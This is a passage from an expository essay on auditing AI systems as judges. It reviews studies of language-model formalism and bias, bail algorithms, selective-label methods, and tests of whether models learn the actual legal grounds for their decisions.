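The absence of a sympathy effect matters for the comparison with Posner and Saran's study. With about 30 judges on each side, the margin of error was around 25 points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect but probably would have detected one of 44 points. A boastful war criminal may provoke a stronger reaction than an unlucky motorist. The popular view that sympathy sways judges while machines follow the law rests largely on one appeal involving two fictional generals.

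### Law against fairness in six short cases

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a study with many more decisions and much shorter cases. Katz and Zamir compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In six experiments, they collected about 50,000 decisions on vignettes, which are brief written descriptions of a situation. In the vignettes, the applicable rule conflicted with the just result.

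People balanced law and justice, but the models did not. When the researchers instructed the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons, and when told to decide on the basis of justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

Invented figures for the bakery dispute show what this pattern would look like. The file now varies in two ways: Hill either did or did not agree to the extra work in writing, and the beams were either rotten, so that she benefited from new ones, or perfectly sound. The entries are the percentage of decisions that award Reyes his $6,000:

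| | Written, rotten | Written, sound | Not written, rotten | Not written, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 70 | 45 | 10 |
| Model told to follow the law | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model told to do justice | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Among the people, written agreement raises the rate of awards by an average of 55 percentage points, and rotten beams raise it by 30. For each model, one factor raises the rate by 100 points and the other has no effect. A court that wanted something between the two models would have to look for a new instruction that made the model weigh both factors, since neither existing instruction does.

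Katz and Zamir asked the models to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding themselves. These prompts made the models somewhat less formalist, though they stayed far more rigid than people. Similar prompts failed in Posner and Saran's study of the war-crimes appeal, and both studies tested GPT-4o. The two results are compatible if the prompts have a small effect. Posner and Saran wanted GPT-4o to decide as the judges had, and a shift of a few points would have left it far from doing so, but Katz and Zamir's study, with tens of thousands of decisions, could detect a change that small.

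When instructed to do justice, the same models abandoned the rules altogether, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that their formalism is built in. They seem able to disregard the law, but they do so only when told to, and then they go too far.

A second apparent conflict concerns precedent. Posner and Saran found that it strongly affected GPT-4o, whereas Katz and Zamir report that it had little effect on the models they tested and more on people. One possible explanation is that the cases differed in how clear the law was. If a vignette states a clear rule and the model already follows it every time, a precedent supporting the rule can't change the model's decisions. The war-crimes appeal had no clear rule, so the precedent could decide the case. If so, a system's sensitivity to precedent depends on the type of case, and an auditor should test it on both clear and unsettled law.

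Requiring reasons also had little effect on the models, whereas it did affect people. Many courts require judges to give reasons partly because writing them may change the judge's mind. On this evidence, a court cannot assume that the same requirement will constrain a machine's decisions.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about courts because the vignettes are short. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, plausibly generalise to actual judging. Most of the evidence they review shows laypeople behaving very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks, so the laypeople in Katz and Zamir's study are a poor substitute for judges. A vignette may also make the conflict between law and fairness unusually obvious, whereas in a real case file the evidence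 of unfairness is scattered among the documents and whoever decides the case has to notice it.

Katz and Zamir present their approach as a way to evaluate models when no answer is demonstrably correct. The factorial design makes this possible because an auditor can report that written agreement shifted the judges' decisions by 55 points and the software's by 100 without deciding which figure is right.

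### Sentences closer to the average than the judges' own

Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and three families of language models gave in two fictional criminal cases. They measured how far each sentence was from the judges' average. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they call the average a conservative benchmark and suggest that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

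The first part of this is less impressive than it sounds. Most judges are some distance from the group's average, so a program that never varies only has to be moderately close to that average to score better than they do on this measure. Suppose that judges' sentences for one robber average seven years, with a standard deviation of four years. A program that always gave ten years would be three years from the average, compared with a typical distance of four for a judge. It would "deviate less than the judges" while imposing sentences about 40 per cent too long by their standards.

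The same example shows that a program can be closer to the judges' average than the judges typically are and still be less accurate. Perry and colleagues reason that models which beat this minimal standard are closer to any plausible correct answer. The program gives the robber ten years. If the right sentence is four, the program is six years out. The judges' typical distance from the right sentence is √(4² + 3²), or five years, so they are more accurate. The inference holds only if the right sentence is close to the average, or lies on the same side of it as the program.

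A factorial version would have been more informative, because two cases are too few to show which facts lengthened a sentence. If the researchers had varied the offender's record and the amount of harm, as the 1979 survey of federal judges did, they could have checked whether the models gave these facts the same weight as judges do. The direction of each model's deviation also matters, for the same reason that the direction of disagreements matters in yes-or-no decisions.

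### Many runs and few judges

These studies have plenty of machine decisions and few judges. To measure the effect of one factor to within 10 points, when about half of all decisions go each way, an experimenter needs

1.96² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 192

judges for each version of that factor, or 384 in total. A factorial design is economical, because every judge counts towards the comparison for each factor, so the same 384 judges would measure the effects of both precedent and sympathy. Measuring how one factor changes the effect of another takes many more. In the war-crimes appeal, the unfavourable precedent seemed to count against Vuković but not against Horvat, a difference of 39 points, yet the margin of error on that figure is close to 60.

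Machine decisions cost almost nothing. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) uses randomised trials to compare models' judgments of what is reasonable with those of ordinary people, and includes over 10,000 simulated judgments. But running GPT-4o a thousand times is like asking one judge a thousand times rather than asking a thousand judges.

Statisticians have a formula for how much such repetition is worth. Suppose that the experimenter has *n* decisions, with *m* from each model, and that a share *ρ* of the variation in the decisions comes from differences between models. The effective number of independent decisions is

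*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If three models each produce 1,000 decisions and half of the variation lies between models (*ρ* = 0.5), the 3,000 decisions provide about as much information as six independent ones. As *ρ* approaches 1, each model nearly always repeats itself, and the equivalent number falls to three. If a table compares 3,000 machine decisions with 31 judges and reports a tiny margin of error for the machines, that margin was calculated as if each run were a separate judge.

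Whether this matters depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to know how the court's own software responds to precedent has only one system to study, and she needs repeated runs to see how often it changes its answer to the same file. The number of models matters when someone concludes from GPT-4o, or from three models, that "AI" is formalist. Even models from different companies may be less independent than judges because their training text overlaps.

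Extra runs also don't make up for having few cases. Spamann and Klöhn used one appeal, Klerman and Spamann one accident, and Perry and colleagues two crimes. A thousand more runs on the war-crimes appeal would measure GPT-4o's response to *Šainović* more precisely, but wouldn't show whether it would respond the same way to a precedent about roofing contracts. For an audit, ten different cases with 20 runs of each version would usually be more useful than one case with 200 runs of each version.

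The two factors varied in an experiment may also explain only a small part of the judges' decisions. Holste and Spamann point out that experiments on irrelevant influences usually leave a large share of the variation unexplained, and that this variation could come from law or from something else. A judge and a machine that respond identically to precedent and sympathy may therefore still respond differently to the factors the experimenter held constant.

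### The findings that recur, and their limits

The studies cover different models, and the results overlap only in part:

| Finding | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated law or precedent moves the model more than it moves judges | War-crimes appeal | GPT-4o |
| | Choice of law | GPT-5 |
| Sympathy or fairness has little effect unless the instructions call for it | War-crimes appeal | GPT-4o |
| | Six vignettes | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
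| Decisions vary less than people's | Six vignettes | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| | Mock juries | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 |

Developers have since replaced all of these models with newer ones. GPT-4o is the best studied of them, because three research groups tested it on quite different tasks.

The mock-jury results are a reason not to read too much into the second finding, because the same model that ignored a general's boast about dead enemies was apparently influenced by a defendant's race. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study, led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila, in which GPT-4o and two other models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but they shared some human biases. According to the manuscript, *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, these biases were strongest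 against White defendants and in cases with multiple accusations.

The difference may come from the task. The war-crimes appeal gave GPT-4o agreed facts and a legal question, so it could treat the general's character as irrelevant. A juror has to decide whom to believe, without a rule for doing so. If irrelevant facts influence a model mainly when it weighs evidence, a test on agreed facts will miss most of the problem. An auditor should therefore vary the parties' race, sex and occupation in cases with disputed facts as well as in appeals on points of law.

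*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people credit victims with better characters, and for halo effects, in which one impressive quality affects how people judge everything else. The models did modestly better than human benchmarks, and one effect of prestige was much smaller, but the results varied enough between models and outputs to limit the models' use in court.

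Judges responded weakly to the law in three experiments, with 31, 61 and 299 judges. They responded strongly to sympathy in the experiment with 31 judges but not in the one with 61. An auditor who expects her software to differ from judges should therefore first compare how closely each follows the stated law, and should not assume that the judges on her panel will be more swayed by sympathy than the software.

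## Who is wrong when the machine and the judge differ

An auditor may know exactly how her software and her judges differ without knowing which of them is wrong. Suppose the arbitrator awards Reyes his $6,000 and the software awards him nothing. To call either award a mistake, the auditor has to compare both with something outside them, such as an answer that lawyers already agree on, a later review of the decision, or the decision's effects.

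### Answers that lawyers agree on

Parts of many cases have answers that no competent lawyer would dispute. Treating Hill's late email as prior consent is a mistake, even if several arbitrators make it. Filing deadlines and the interest due on a debt also have such answers, as did the choice of state under Wyoming's rule in the car-accident experiment.

Hasday argues that baseball's automated umpire has this kind of acceptance and that no system used in court does. Major League Baseball grades its human umpires against the machine.

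Later evidence can also settle a disputed fact. Hasday suggests testing software on transcripts of trials in which DNA or other evidence later confirmed or contradicted the original finding. This would be a good test of fact-finding, but the sample would be unusual, because DNA rarely settles contract disputes and people mostly seek new tests when they already doubt a verdict.

Auditors have the fewest agreed answers for the questions on which software and judges are most likely to differ. Lawyers broadly accept that the aim of interpreting a contract is to find what the parties intended when they made it. In theory that question has a right answer, but nothing that happens later reveals it. Software and judges will seldom differ over deadlines and arithmetic, which have agreed answers because they are easy. A perfect score on such questions is weak evidence of how the software would handle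 a harder one, such as waiver.

### Appeals and expert panels

When lawyers disagree about a decision, a court system can still declare it wrong by reversing it on appeal. Hasday proposes using appeals to compare software with judges at the same level. Cases would go to one or the other at random, and whichever agreed more often with the higher court would count as more accurate. He reasons that a hierarchy of courts is already based on the assumption that higher judges are more likely to be right.

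The method works best for decisions based on written documents, such as rulings on motions to dismiss, in which the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. It works badly when a trial judge has decided whether to believe a witness, because the appeal judges did not see the witness. Appeal courts also often defer to findings of fact, so they may uphold a decision they would not have made.

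The cases that reach an appeal are also a selection. In this invented example, human judges and software each decide 1,000 similar claims:

| | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed | Share of all decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 200 | 80 | 40% | 8% |
| Software | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5% |

The software does worse than the judges on one percentage and better on the other. Neither percentage measures how many of the unreviewed decisions were wrong. If only refused claimants appeal, a program that granted every claim would never be reversed, even if many of those grants were wrong.

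Hasday illustrates a solution with the American immigration courts, where the 23 members of the Board of Immigration Appeals review decisions on the written record. The losing side takes about a quarter of the Board's decisions to a federal appeals court. In 2005 one of those courts said it had reversed the Board, in whole or in part, in 40 per cent of such cases over the previous year. Hasday imagines filling some seats on the Board with software and having a new court automatically review a random sample of decisions by the software and the human members. Random review would remove the distortion caused by who chooses to appeal.

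But Board members decide around five appeals every working day. If software did better than them, the reason might only be that they have too little time, and hiring more members could then bring a similar improvement.

Even random review measures agreement with a higher authority, which can be mistaken. Hasday quotes Justice Robert Jackson's remark about the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". A lower court that correctly follows a precedent will also be reversed if the higher court uses that case to overrule the precedent. Hasday would leave such cases out of the comparison.

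The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose proposal Hasday discusses, avoids the hierarchy by using a panel of experts, such as retired judges. He would let software replace human judges once the panel found its written opinions more persuasive than theirs. Volokh thinks that being persuaded by an opinion is essentially the same as being convinced that its result is legally correct. Hasday disagrees, because an opinion can change a reader's view considerably and still leave her thinking that the result is wrong, while a one-line opinion that reaches the right result may not change her view at all. He also doubts that people would agree on who the experts are.

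Hasday's first objection is especially serious for language models, which produce fluent argument easily. An auditor could reduce the problem by asking each expert to decide the case from the file before reading any opinion, and by concealing who or what wrote the opinions. She would then learn what the experts first thought of the case and whether reading the opinions changed their minds.

### Outcomes that a judge's decision hides

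Decisions can also be judged by their consequences, which does not depend on anyone's legal opinion. Hasday divides the argument for doing so into three steps: people agree on the aim of a type of decision, they can measure success, and the machine does better on that measure. The argument fails at the first step for sentencing, because punishment has several competing aims, and at the second for contract law, because no later event will show whether Reyes deserved his money.

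Bail comes closest to being a decision that can be checked against later events. A judge decides whether an arrested person can await trial at liberty, and the law usually directs her to consider the risk that he will flee or commit a crime. Within months the court knows whether he came back or was arrested again, but only if she released him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, describe how this makes it hard to compare people with machines. The "label" is the outcome attached to each case, and the judge's decisions determine which cases have one.

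Estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released can be badly wrong. Suppose that 100 defendants have the same age, charge and record in the court's data. The judge detains 20 of them, several of whom she saw threaten a witness outside the courtroom. Of the 80 she releases, 8 reoffend, or 10 per cent. A program that uses only the court's data recommends releasing everyone. If an analyst assumes that 10 per cent of the detained defendants would also have reoffended, he adds 2 reoffenders, for a total of 10. But if half of them would have reoffended, the total is 18. The program then looks much safer than it is because the analyst ignored what the judge saw.

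The same gap affects how developers build such programs. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns about models trained only on outcomes that past decisions made observable. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* examines how such training can lead a bail algorithm to treat white and Black defendants differently even when they are equally likely to misbehave. It used the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes. The corrected algorithms no longer discriminated in this sense and predicted more accurately.

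### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction that avoids guessing what most detained people would have done. It starts with the most lenient judge, because her decisions reveal the most outcomes, and uses the machine only to detain more people than she did. An invented example shows the steps:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 90 reoffend.
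2. The machine ranks those 90 by risk, without seeing what happened, and detains the 10 it considers riskiest.
3. The records show that 5 of these 10 reoffended. Detaining them would have prevented those offences, leaving 7 reoffenders among the 80 people still released.
4. A stricter judge with a similar caseload also released 80 of 100 defendants, and 10 of them reoffended.

At the same release rate, 7 of the defendants the machine releases reoffend, compared with 10 of those the stricter judge releases. Matching the release rates matters because any decider can reduce reoffending by detaining more people. Detaining 10 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants at random would have caught one or two reoffenders. The stricter judge detained 10 more people than the lenient judge and had 2 fewer reoffenders, which is hardly better than chance. The machine caught 5.

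This conclusion assumes that the two caseloads are alike, which random assignment ensures over many cases. If a clerk sends the stricter judge the more dangerous defendants, her 10 reoffenders may be a good result. It also assumes that both judges release defendants under the same conditions. If the lenient judge imposes curfews and drug tests, her defendants may reoffend less for reasons unrelated to how the machine ranked them.

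Contraction also cannot test a machine that is more lenient than the most lenient judge. Here that judge released 90 per cent, so the method works for release rates up to 90 per cent. If the judge had released only 60 per cent, the records could not show what would happen at 70.

The calculation also assumes, less obviously, that the machine would detain the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained. It therefore tests her refusals to release combined with the machine's ranking. On its own, the machine might have released some of those 10 and detained others instead. If those exchanges produced four more reoffenders overall, the machine would have 11 and do worse than the stricter judge. The problem shrinks as the lenient judge's release rate approaches 100 per cent.

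Finally, a real comparison needs far more cases. The difference between 7 and 10 reoffenders in 80 is about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of more than 9 points. Each judge would have to release more than 500 people for the margin to be no larger than the difference.

### The New York bail study

In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied similar reasoning to bail in New York City. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that Kleinberg's algorithm built many decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Kleinberg's team used the random assignment of cases to judges of differing leniency to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tried a range of assumptions.

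According to a passage Hasday quotes, the algorithm could, in simulations, have cut crime by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jailed 18.5 to 41.9 per cent fewer people without any increase in crime. "Crime" is misleading here because the researchers measured it mainly by failures to appear in court, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note.

The study also suggests that the judges misjudged risk. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges, like the one in the example, drew their additional detainees from across the whole range of risk rather than just jailing the next most dangerous people. The judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing lower-risk people accused of serious ones.

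A model trained to predict the judges' decisions, rather than the defendants' behaviour, also did better than the judges. It had learned their usual pattern without the variation from case to case. When such a model disagrees with a judge, its decision may therefore be the better one, even though an agreement rate would count the disagreement against the model.

The main objection is that judges may have aims that the measure leaves out, a problem economists call omitted payoffs. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 30 per cent risk of missing court and looks after two small children, and the second has a 25 per cent risk and lives alone. The judge releases the parent, while the machine releases the other defendant. The machine did better on missed court dates, but the judge may have thought that keeping the children out of care mattered more than a 5-point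 difference in risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues reasonably answered that the law required the judges in their data to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so a judge who gave weight to a defendant's children was departing from the law. They also checked whether judges had been making allowances for defendants' jobs or marriages, and the gains remained. But judges may have had other motives, such as wanting to treat serious charges severely whatever the risk.

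Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data under weaker assumptions about what judges value. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with the algorithm's where such mistakes occurred improved the results, but the benefit of replacing every decision depended on how one valued the different consequences. His analysis is more persuasive than the headline figures because it separates prediction errors from differences in aims.

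Other critics reject the measures themselves. Hasday reports their argument that missing court is different from fleeing, since people also miss hearings because of medical emergencies, childcare or forgetfulness. An arrest is also a poor measure of danger, because the police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they watch most closely. Some also consider reducing racial disparities an equally important aim of bail. The New York algorithm could reduce both disparities and crime in the simulations, but the arrest records would still be biased.

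### Judge alone, judge with a score, and score alone

Contraction estimates what would happen if a machine made the decisions. Courts more often give the machine's advice to a judge, who may ignore it or follow it when she shouldn't. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) developed a way to compare the judge alone, the machine alone and the judge with the machine's advice, and applied it to a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin.

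Judges there chose between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and a signature bond, which releases the person without one. In about half of the 1,891 cases, selected at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers counted two kinds of error. A harmful release is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or reoffends, and a needless bail is cash bail for someone who would have done neither without it.

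The court cannot see needless bails directly, because of selective labels. Random assignment solves part of this problem, as an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows:

| | Released, behaved well | Released, reoffended | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| Judge with score | 575 | 145 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have behaved well if released. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would. If the judges who saw the score released 15 more of these people, 15 fewer must have received needless bail. The score therefore caused 5 more harmful releases and 15 fewer needless bails, a net reduction of 10 errors.

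The two errors need not count equally. If ℓ is the seriousness of a needless bail compared with a harmful release, then

change in total harm = change in harmful releases − ℓ × change in harmless releases

In the example this is 5 − 15ℓ, which is zero when ℓ is one third. Someone who thinks a harmful release is more than three times as bad as needless bail should therefore prefer the judge without the score. Statistical methods can estimate the 5 and the 15, but not ℓ.

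No group of defendants in Dane County had their bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the score, the decisions compared as follows:

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the score can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. The judge released the 195 people in the top right cell, whom the score would have detained, so the court saw how they behaved. Suppose that 40 of them reoffended. The judge was then wrong about those 40, and the score would have been wrong about the other 155, which is 115 more errors than the judge made. The judge detained another 89 people whom the score would have released, so their outcomes are unknown. If all 89 would have behaved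 well, the difference falls to 26 errors, and if all would have reoffended, it rises to 204, so the judge makes fewer errors than the score in either case.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed these limits using the other half of the experiment and information about each defendant. They found that giving judges the score did not significantly change their error rate. The judges agreed with the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it and in about 76 per cent after seeing it. Following the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judges imposed.

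An earlier version of the study, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), shows how the comparison depends on ℓ. For missed court dates, judges were clearly preferable if a needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a harmful release. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The score was not clearly preferable at any value of ℓ the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. But many people would consider a violent crime far more than three times as bad as a needless bail, and for them the comparison is inconclusive.

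The researchers also gave the language model Llama 3 the same inputs that the score uses and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. It too imposed more needless bail than the judges. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about newer models. The model also had only a short list of characteristics, whereas the judges were at the hearing.

One weakness of the definition of error is that it counts cash bail as correct for people who would miss court with or without it, even though bail prevents nothing in those cases. Cash bail also differs from detention, because some people pay and go home. The results come from one county, and the full experiment could change them because the interim data cover about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled.

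The Dane County and New York studies tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The New York study compared a more complex model with judges at the same jailing rate. The Dane County score recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of the cases in the table, while the judges imposed it in 25 per cent. A tool that ranks people well by risk can still lead to more needless bail if its threshold is too strict. An auditor should therefore compare the system with judges both at the threshold the court will use and at the judges' own rate. Without both comparisons, she cannot tell whether the problem is poor prediction or a threshold that is too strict.

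Judges who overrule a score can also be right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm they overruled. Those who did better were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Those who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an auditor should examine what prompted each disagreement before deciding who was wrong.

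### The standard a court should want

Measurements like these cannot settle what counts as good judging. One view is that a judge's task is to apply the law, so a system should be evaluated by how faithfully it does so. On this view, the judges who responded more to the general's character than to precedent need to justify doing so, and GPT-4o did better by ignoring character. The wide gaps between asylum judges are also a failing, since the law can hardly require that a claim's outcome depend on who hears it.

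Posner and Saran draw the opposite conclusion from the war-crimes appeal. GPT-4o behaved like law students, and experienced judges are generally better at judging than students. They therefore see its formalism as a limitation and the judges' departures from formalism as "essential features" of the judicial process. They argue that an experienced judge can tell when following precedent would produce injustice, and they doubt that applying rules strictly is often desirable.

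The inference from experience is the weak step. Judges may be better than students at managing a trial or assessing a witness without being better in every way the two groups differ. The appeal is also an awkward example of wise discretion, because remorse is a familiar reason to shorten a sentence but not to overturn a conviction. Posner and Saran's case would be stronger if the judges had departed from precedent because it was unjust to both generals.

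Someone who judges decisions by their consequences would ask both sides for evidence. If discretion is valuable, it should lead to better results somewhere. The bail research is mixed on this, since some judges used additional information well and others jailed people for reasons that predicted little. Measuring consequences can also support fidelity to law. When a statute limits judges to considering flight and danger, counting missed court dates and new crimes is a rough check on whether they are following it.

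A defender of fidelity would reply that consequences are a poor guide when the law gives someone a right. Suppose refusing every builder who lacked written consent led to clearer contracts and fewer disputes. A legislature would then have a good reason to abolish waiver, but an arbitrator would not be justified in denying Reyes a defence that the law still gives him. The same reply applies to ℓ, because how many needless bails are worth one prevented crime is a political question. An auditor who sets ℓ at 1 without saying so has answered it herself.

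Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, defend human judgment for reasons that do not depend on its quality. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to being judged in turn. A juror who convicts someone of theft knows that she could one day be the defendant, so her verdict is an act of self-government among equals. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison, so on this argument something is lost when software decides a case, even if a judge would have reached the same result.

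Hasday points to research suggesting that people distrust machine judges mainly because they expect the machines to be less accurate. If so, public resistance might fade as the software improves. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's claim is about what citizens owe one another, so public acceptance of machine judges would not refute it.

Their argument seems stronger for juries than for some professional judges. An American immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a bail judge is much less likely than most defendants to spend a night in jail. The argument also doesn't settle how much of the judging a human has to do. A judge who signs whatever the software drafts could be put on trial herself, but it is doubtful that she has judged anyone.

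## Comparing the machine's reasons with the judge's

A litigant who loses to software will want to know the grounds for the decision, and an auditor will want to know whether the law recognises those grounds. Neither can learn this from a high rate of agreement with judges. A 1993 experiment shows why, using an invented law simple enough that the experimenter knew every ground in advance.

### A benefit with six conditions

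Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

1. She had reached pensionable age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. She had paid contributions in four of the last five years.
3. She was married to the patient.
4. She was not absent from the United Kingdom.
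5. Her capital did not exceed £3,000.
6. She lived within a set distance of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient was an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained three neural networks on 2,400 program-generated claims, half of them eligible, each with 52 irrelevant facts added. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and training adjusts the connections between them until the output matches the known answers. On 2,000 new claims, the networks were right 98.75 to 99.25 per cent of the time.

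He then built claims that met every condition except possibly the first, and varied only age and sex. Two of the networks granted the benefit at almost any age. The third responded somewhat to age, but it accepted claimants who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. All three ignored the distance condition.

They could score so well because most ineligible claims failed for several reasons at once. The program had designed 200 of the 1,200 ineligible claims to fail each condition, and every claim also had roughly an even chance of failing each of the others. A network that has learned *k* of the six conditions, and assumes that claimants meet the rest, should therefore wrongly grant about

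200 × (6 − *k*) / 2ᵏ

ineligible claims. If it knows only one condition, it makes 500 mistakes. If it knows four, it makes 25, which is about 1 per cent of the 2,400 claims.

When Bench-Capon tested the same networks on claims that failed at most one condition, they scored only 72 to 77 per cent. He then trained new versions on such claims. The largest network never got much above 80 per cent, but the other two reached about 98 per cent. Retraining also improved the treatment of age. The gap between the qualifying ages for men and women was now the correct five years, although both sexes still qualified 15 years too early.

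Retraining barely changed the scores on the original test. The simplest network scored 99.25 per cent both before and after, so an auditor with only that test could not have distinguished a network that ignored age from one that roughly applied the rule.

The same thing could easily happen with builders' claims. If most builders who lose at arbitration have neither written consent nor a proper invoice, software that checks only the invoice will agree with the arbitrators in nearly every case. But it will also award Reyes his $6,000 without considering the writing clause, because he has an invoice.

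### Testing one condition at a time

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, turned this check into a general method. They compare it to unit testing, in which programmers test each part of a program separately. For each condition they want to test, they build cases that meet all the other conditions, so a system can do well only if it has learned the condition being tested.

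Steging and colleagues repeated the welfare experiment with modern networks and up to 50,000 training claims, then moved to a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused. Their version of these rules uses ten yes-or-no facts and includes exceptions, such as a justification for an otherwise unlawful act. They report that the method shows which parts of a rule a network has learned, and that training cases designed to target the gaps can improve what it learns.

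Even these special tests need a baseline. One of them isolates imputability, which is whether the law attributes an act to the person who did it. That person has to pay in 112 of the test's 128 cases, so a network that ignored imputability would still score 87.5 per cent on a test meant to catch that failure. The auditor needs to look separately at the 16 cases without imputability.

The method also requires someone to write down the conditions. Bench-Capon concluded that nobody can evaluate a network's grounds without independent knowledge of the subject, since a person who had never heard of the age condition would not think to test for it. An auditor could list the conditions in the American disability Grid Rules or in Hill's writing clause, but not those for a standard such as a reasonable price. For standards, what judges say in their opinions is usually the best available guide to what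 matters.

### Shared facts and shared precedents

The simplest way to compare two opinions is to list the facts each cites and count those that appear in both. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights make this easy, because the court numbers its paragraphs and refers back to them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) counted shared facts as part of a study of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4. They gave the model the facts and the relevant national law from recent judgments on freedom of expression, and asked it to write an assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation.

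The usual measure of overlap is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × facts cited by both / (facts cited by the model + facts cited by the court)

GPT-5.4's citations had an F1 score of 0.51 to 0.53 against the court's, and the score was not higher mainly because the model cited too many paragraphs. It cited about 21 per case, while the court cited about 13. If nine of them were the same, F1 would be 18/34, or 0.53. The model found most of the paragraphs the court relied on, including 81 to 86 per cent of those in its input, and it never cited a paragraph that did not exist.

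A score of 0.53 is hard to interpret without knowing what a system that cited every paragraph would score. Suppose a statement of facts has 40 paragraphs and the court relies on 13. A program that cited all 40 would score 26/53, or 0.49. An auditor should calculate this figure for her own files before treating an overlap of one half as a sign of similar reasoning.

Two opinions can also cite the same fact for different purposes, which a count of shared citations would record as agreement. In the bakery case, the arbitrator might mention Hill's email because it makes the telephone call more believable, while the software treats it as her written consent.

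Precedents have the same problem, because lawyers cite cases to distinguish them as well as to follow them. One arbitrator might cite a well-known decision on waiver and apply it to Reyes, while another might cite it to explain why a few words on the telephone do not amount to a waiver. An auditor therefore has to record how each opinion uses a precedent and check where the software got its list. Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the precedents that the court had cited and asked it to put them in the right places. That was reasonable, since a faulty search could have spoiled the rest of the assessment, but any overlap in precedents would not show whether the model could have found them. Replacing one precedent with another, as in the war-crimes experiment, is a better way to check whether a precedent affects the result.

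### Marking an opinion step by step

In freedom-of-expression cases, the human rights court asks, in a set order, whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last question usually concerns proportionality, meaning whether the restriction went further than its aim could justify. Raina and colleagues used these four questions as a marking scheme.

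GPT-5.4 wrote assessments under three sets of instructions. One did not mention the court's method, one included a legal expert's description of the four steps, and one had the model work out the method from the court's own guide. Three senior law students then marked assessments of 22 cases, with the court's reasoning beside them. They noted whether each step was present and scored, out of 5, how fully it covered what the court had said.

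| Instructions | Steps present | Average score per step | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method given | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predict "violation" | – | – | 77% |

The expert's instructions produced the fullest reasoning but did not improve prediction. The 82 per cent in the first row is 18 of 22 cases, only one more than the rest, so none of the three versions clearly beat a program that always answers "violation".

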